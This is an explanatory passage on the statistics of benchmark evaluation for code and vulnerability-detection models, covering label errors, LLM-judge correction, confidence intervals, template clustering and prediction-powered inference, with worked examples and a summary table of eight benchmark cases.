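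Label errors matter most when models are very accurate. With 5% wrong labels, a model that is 80% accurate is marked wrong on 23% of the items, and about one in six of those answers is actually right. A model that is 98% accurate is marked wrong on 6.8% of the items, and nearly three-quarters of those answers are right. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether systems can tell the meanings of a word apart, similarly finds that label noise governs the ranking once systems pass 90%.

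### Wrong labels that a model has learned

The wrong labels often follow a pattern, and a model can learn it. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer as the label on a share r of the mislabelled items. For yes-or-no questions,

observed accuracy − true accuracy = e(2r − 1)

If r is below one half, the errors lower the score, as they do for an accurate model when they fall at random. If the model reproduces more than half of the wrong labels, they raise it. Here are two invented models on a test with 10% wrong labels:

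| | Right on well-labelled items | Matches wrong labels | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 95% | 86% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 83% | 89% |

Model B is 12 points worse but scores three points higher.

Chong and colleagues found that label errors changed a model's score for tagging each word in a tweet as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Crowd workers' majority labels differed from experts' labels on 20.46% of the words. A model trained on the crowd's labels scored 89.3% against those labels but only 82.0% against the experts'.

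A perfect tagger would get only about 79.5% on the crowd's labels. In general, a model that scores above 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels, must be reproducing some of the errors. BigVul's detectors also score higher than an analyst who made no mistakes could. A model that scores below 1 − e may still be copying some errors while making many mistakes of its own.

### Errors in one direction

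Labels taken from security fixes are wrong much more often when they say "vulnerable" than when they say "safe". Suppose a detector flags 100 functions, 90 of which have the label "vulnerable", so its measured precision is 90%. If only half of the vulnerable labels are correct, about 45 of the 90 are real flaws:

true precision = measured precision × label accuracy = 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

This assumes that the safe labels are right and that the detector flags mislabelled functions as often as truly vulnerable ones.

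Zhang and Chen's audit of BigVul provides a test of the formula. Between 40.5% and 56.6% of the vulnerable labels were correct, depending on how the undecided cases are counted. LineVul's measured precision of 91% should therefore have fallen to between 37% and 52%, and it fell to 47%. Its recall hardly changed, which suggests that it did flag both kinds of function about equally often.

The formula underestimates the precision of a detector that can tell truly vulnerable functions from mislabelled ones. If the detector in the example flags 80% of the truly vulnerable functions but only 20% of the mislabelled ones, four-fifths of the 90 are real flaws and its true precision is 72%. Undiscovered flaws among the functions labelled safe would raise it further.

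Marking can also go wrong when the labels are right. Some tests, such as ChainVul, use a language model as a judge to decide whether a written answer matches the label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a judge by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If it accepts a share s of the right answers and w of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is

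a = (observed accuracy − w) / (s − w)

For example, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones will score a model at 60% when its true accuracy is 53%.

Both rates can vary from model to model. If a second model is also 53% accurate but writes more persuasively, the judge might accept 30% of its wrong answers and give it a score of 65%. Correcting that score with the first model's rates gives 60%, so the second model appears to be about six points ahead even though the two are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats a correction shared between models as needing justification, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

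### How much of a score is chance

In the Python call-graph tests by Venkatesh and colleagues, mistral-large's call graphs were complete for 76 of 126 programs, or 60.3%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of test items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. A different draw would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% interval for n yes-or-no results with an average of p is

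p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For mistral-large, this is 60.3% ± 8.5 points, or about 52% to 69%.

A confidence interval for a score treats the test programs as a random sample from a larger population. That population is mostly hypothetical for a micro-benchmark, because its creators chose the programs to cover particular features. The interval can still help readers avoid reading much into a difference of a few points. But it doesn't account for label errors, so a very large test with bad labels can have a narrow interval around the wrong score.

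gpt-4o's graphs were complete for 63 of the same programs, or 50%. The difference between the two models is 10.3 points, with an interval of ±12.2 if the results are treated as separate samples, so it could be due to chance. But both models took the same tests, and Miller recommends comparing such results item by item. The same items tend to be hard for both models, and this comparison removes that shared variation. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to ±8.6 points and no longer includes zero. The published totals don't give the correlation, but anyone can calculate it from the raw outputs that Venkatesh and colleagues released.

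PyCG leads mistral-large by 24.6 points on this measure, with an interval of ±10.6 even when one treats the results as separate samples, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The usual formula for a confidence interval works poorly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes.

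For 76 out of 126, the Wilson interval is 51.6% to 68.4%, which is almost the same as before. The choice of formula matters more near 100%. When deepseek-chat predicted 49 of 50 CRUXEval outputs correctly, the usual formula gives an interval of 94% to 102%, while Wilson's gives 89.5% to 99.6%. The model also got 85 out of 85 right on another small test. The usual interval for that score is 100% to 100%, which would mean the model never makes a mistake. Wilson's lower limit for a perfect score is n / (n + 1.96²), which is 95.7% for n = 85.

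### Thousands of variants from a few templates

These intervals assume that the items are independent. Two programs made from one template are not, because a model that understands the template will probably get both right. If there are m variants of each template, n items contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, every variant counts fully, and if ρ is 1, all the variants of a template count as one item.

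Suppose a generator makes 7,000 programs, about as many as TypeEvalPy's, with 50 from each of 140 templates. With ρ = 0.74, they are worth

7,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.74) = 188

independent programs. Making more variants would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 140 / 0.74 = 189. The only way to get much more information is to write more templates.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated the ρ of 0.74 for one small language model on school mathematics problems. Nobody seems to have published ρ for TypeEvalPy's templates. If it were only 0.1, the 7,000 programs would give about as much information as 1,190 independent ones.

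Qiu also measured the effect directly by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set consisted of ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

This 3.5-fold increase is larger than the 2.8-fold increase the formula predicts. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the draws of 100 templates took a large share of those available, so those scores varied unusually little. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted and measured increases were almost equal.

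Tasks from real code also cluster by project, though the correlation can be much weaker. Qiu found a typical ρ of 0.034 between tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in 12 Python projects. The score's standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks chosen at random and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two projects. The correlation may be stronger in vulnerability tests, since functions from one project often share a style and a single fix can supply several functions.

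An evaluator can widen the interval after the test by calculating the standard error from whole clusters instead of single items. Miller found that this made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. But Bowyer and colleagues found these intervals unreliable for small tests as well, and a test with only two projects provides little information about how projects differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results on other items or other systems.

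### A small clean test or a large mislabelled one

The formulas also let us calculate when a few correct labels are better than many doubtful ones. With a true accuracy of 90% and 5% random label errors, the observed accuracy is 86%, a bias of 4 points that adding more items does not reduce.

A clean test has no such bias, but its score varies by chance. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 4 points when n is about 56. So 57 clean items drawn at random from the same population estimate the model's accuracy better on average than a mislabelled test with a 4-point bias, whatever that test's size.

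The number depends heavily on both inputs:

| True accuracy | Wrong labels | Bias | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.8 points | about 1,400 |
| 90% | 5% | 4 points | 57 |
| 90% | 20% | 16 points | 4 |
| 60% | 5% | 1 point | about 2,400 |

Four clean items are too few for a good test, and they do better here only because the alternative is off by 16 points. Even with 57 items, the interval is nearly eight points either way.

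The calculation applies to estimating one model's accuracy, and ranking models gives a different answer. If two models are 90% and 85% accurate and make their mistakes independently, a test with 57 correctly labelled items will fail to score the better one higher about one time in four. A very large test with 5% random label errors shrinks the gap from 5 points to 4.5 but almost always ranks them correctly. However, if one of the models has learned the errors, the large test can rank them incorrectly every time.

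A clean test also needs items from the same population as the code it is meant to represent. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on real code but 95% accurate on short handwritten programs. A clean test of such programs will overestimate its accuracy on real code by about 15 points, whether it has 57 items or 57,000. With yes-or-no questions, a large real-world test would need random errors in 25% of its labels to be that far off, since 0.25 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.15.

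These figures quantify the main disagreement between supporters of micro-benchmarks and supporters of real-world datasets, and neither side can settle it by pointing to only one kind of error. BigVul's vulnerable labels are wrong often enough that a modest, correctly labelled sample of real functions would be better, but the short programs in micro-benchmarks are not a sample of real functions.

### Whether label errors reorder models

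*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known study of label errors in benchmarks, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item selected for checking. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong.

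They then compared 34 models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking essentially unchanged. The order changed drastically only on the mislabelled photographs for which the workers had agreed on a better label. On these, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

These mislabelled photographs made up 2.9% of the test. To simulate a test with more label errors, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled photographs until the mislabelled share rose. At about 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at learning the labellers' systematic errors.

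The way the photographs were chosen could also have favoured certain models. The algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag labels and suggest replacements, so the set consists of photographs where ResNet-50's suggested label was preferred to the original. The two models that did best on it were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Chong and colleagues warn more generally that using a model to clean a test may bias it towards similar models.

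Label errors did change how systems ranked in a study of a task closer to code analysis, turning an English question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found faults in 52.8% of the items in one benchmark and 62.8% in another. In one faulty item, the query swapped longitude and latitude. The researchers corrected a random sample of 100 items from the first benchmark's development set and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. Systems moved by up to nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

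With only 100 items, the corrected ranking is uncertain. But before correction, the ranking on those items correlated strongly with the ranking on the full set (0.85) and only weakly with the corrected ranking (0.32). Sampling chance therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the change.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a milder effect for 103 models on difficult photographs. The best model's score rose by eight points when the marking accepted corrected answers as well as the original labels. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so about one in 20 pairs of models changed order. Some of the best model's answers that were originally marked correct had matched wrong labels.

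These results fit the formulas fairly well. A few scattered label errors lower every model's score but seldom change the ranking. The ranking is more likely to change when errors are common, when the models' scores are close, or when some models match the wrong labels more often than others.

### When the mix of cases changes the order

Most of gpt-4o's apparent improvement on TypeEvalPy's generated programs came from a different mix of cases. The mix also affects F1 and can change which of two models has the higher overall accuracy.

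If one model is better on every kind of item, it scores higher on any mix of them. Otherwise, which model scores higher depends on the mix. Suppose one model gets 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right, while another gets 90% and 70%. Both score 86% when 80% of the items are easy. The first model scores higher if more of the items are easy, and the second if fewer are.

An evaluator can reweight the results to match the mix of code that matters, but this can't make up for having few items of one kind. Suppose a test has 980 easy items and 20 hard ones, and a model gets 90% and 50% of them right. If half of the real work is hard, the model's reweighted score is 70%, with an interval of ±11 points, which is wide because half of the score depends on only 20 items.

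### Correcting a score with a hand-checked sample

Researchers can combine many doubtful labels with a few good ones by checking a random sample by hand, estimating how much the wrong labels distort the score, and correcting the score by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which combines a machine's predictions with a small set of reliable measurements. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians had used the same formula for averages since the 1970s.

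Suppose a dataset has 10,000 functions with automatic yes-or-no labels, and a model's answers match 86% of them. The researchers check the labels of 400 functions, chosen at random:

| Result of the check | Functions | Change to the model's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 380 | None |
| Label wrong, model's answer right | 18 | +1 |
| Label wrong, model's answer wrong | 2 | −1 |

The average change is (18 − 2) / 400, or 4 points, so the corrected score is 86% + 4 = 90%. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.22, which gives an interval of

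1.96 × 0.22 / √400 = 2.2 points

either way. Using only the 400 checked functions would give about ±2.9 points, and the researchers would need to check roughly 740 to get down to ±2.2. The automatic labels therefore save about 340 checks, even though one in 20 is wrong.

The saving shrinks as the automatic labels get worse. For a model that is 90% accurate, it disappears once about 10% of the labels are wrong. Above that, the simple correction does worse than ignoring the automatic labels. A later version of the method avoids this by giving poor labels less weight, or none. The method would therefore help much more with a dataset like PrimeVul than with BigVul, although someone would have to check the "safe" labels in both.

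Each model needs its own correction. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, Model A needs 9 points added and Model B needs 6 taken away. Applying one average correction to both would leave Model B in front. Mozer shows that this kind of bias does not shrink as people check more items. Once people have checked 400 functions, a script can reuse those labels to calculate the right correction for any model that has answered them.

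The sample must also be random. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), which applies the method to testing models, warns that its guarantees fail if the checked items do not represent the rest. Checking only the answers that the test marked wrong finds many label errors, but it can only raise a score because it misses the wrong labels that a model matched. For Model B, it would raise the score from 89% to 91%, when the true accuracy is 83%.

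Targeted checking is useful for repairing a dataset. Chong and colleagues found that when a language model ranked items by how unlikely their labels seemed, people could often find more than half of the errors by checking less than a tenth of the data. Researchers could use this kind of ranking to decide which labels to fix, and a separate random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

### The eight cases side by side

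In this table, "up" means a score overstates how well a model would do with correct labels or on real code, and "down" means the opposite. The last column covers only comparisons researchers have made.

| Case | Source of labels | Main fault | Direction of the skew | Did rankings change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeEvalPy | Experts, then templates | Short programs and many near-copies | Up | Yes. Mistral-large narrowly passed gpt-4o on the generated set, and pytype fell behind MonkeyType on real packages |
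| ManyTypes4Py | Developers, and Pyre for most variables | `Any` where Pyre found no type | Down before fine-tuning, up after | Yes, but the two models were close. Codestral passed Qwen2.5-Coder without the `Any` labels |
| PyCG and SWARM-CG | Experts | Common and rare features count about equally | Up for PyCG's recall | No for three static tools. Language models were not in the comparison on real packages |
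| Juliet and OWASP | Authors who planted the flaws | Revealing names and repeated patterns | Mostly up, but it depends on the prompt | Yes. GPT-5 went from seventh on OWASP to first on real projects |
| BigVul and PrimeVul | Security fixes | Many wrong "vulnerable" labels in BigVul | Up for detectors that learned the errors, down for accurate ones | CodeT5 stayed ahead of LineVul after correction |
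| Single functions without context | Security fixes | The code shown may not settle the answer | Down for careful analysis, up for surface traits | Yes with basic prompts. GPT-4o passed GPT-4o-mini when both worked as agents |
| Computed answers | Running the code, or analysis tools | Short programs, and runs that cover one input | Up | The top two models swapped on longer programs, by a margin small enough to be chance |
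| Flaws in full-size projects | Planted flaws, reproduced crashes and human review | Hard-to-find flaws are missing from the count | Up for recall | Unknown |
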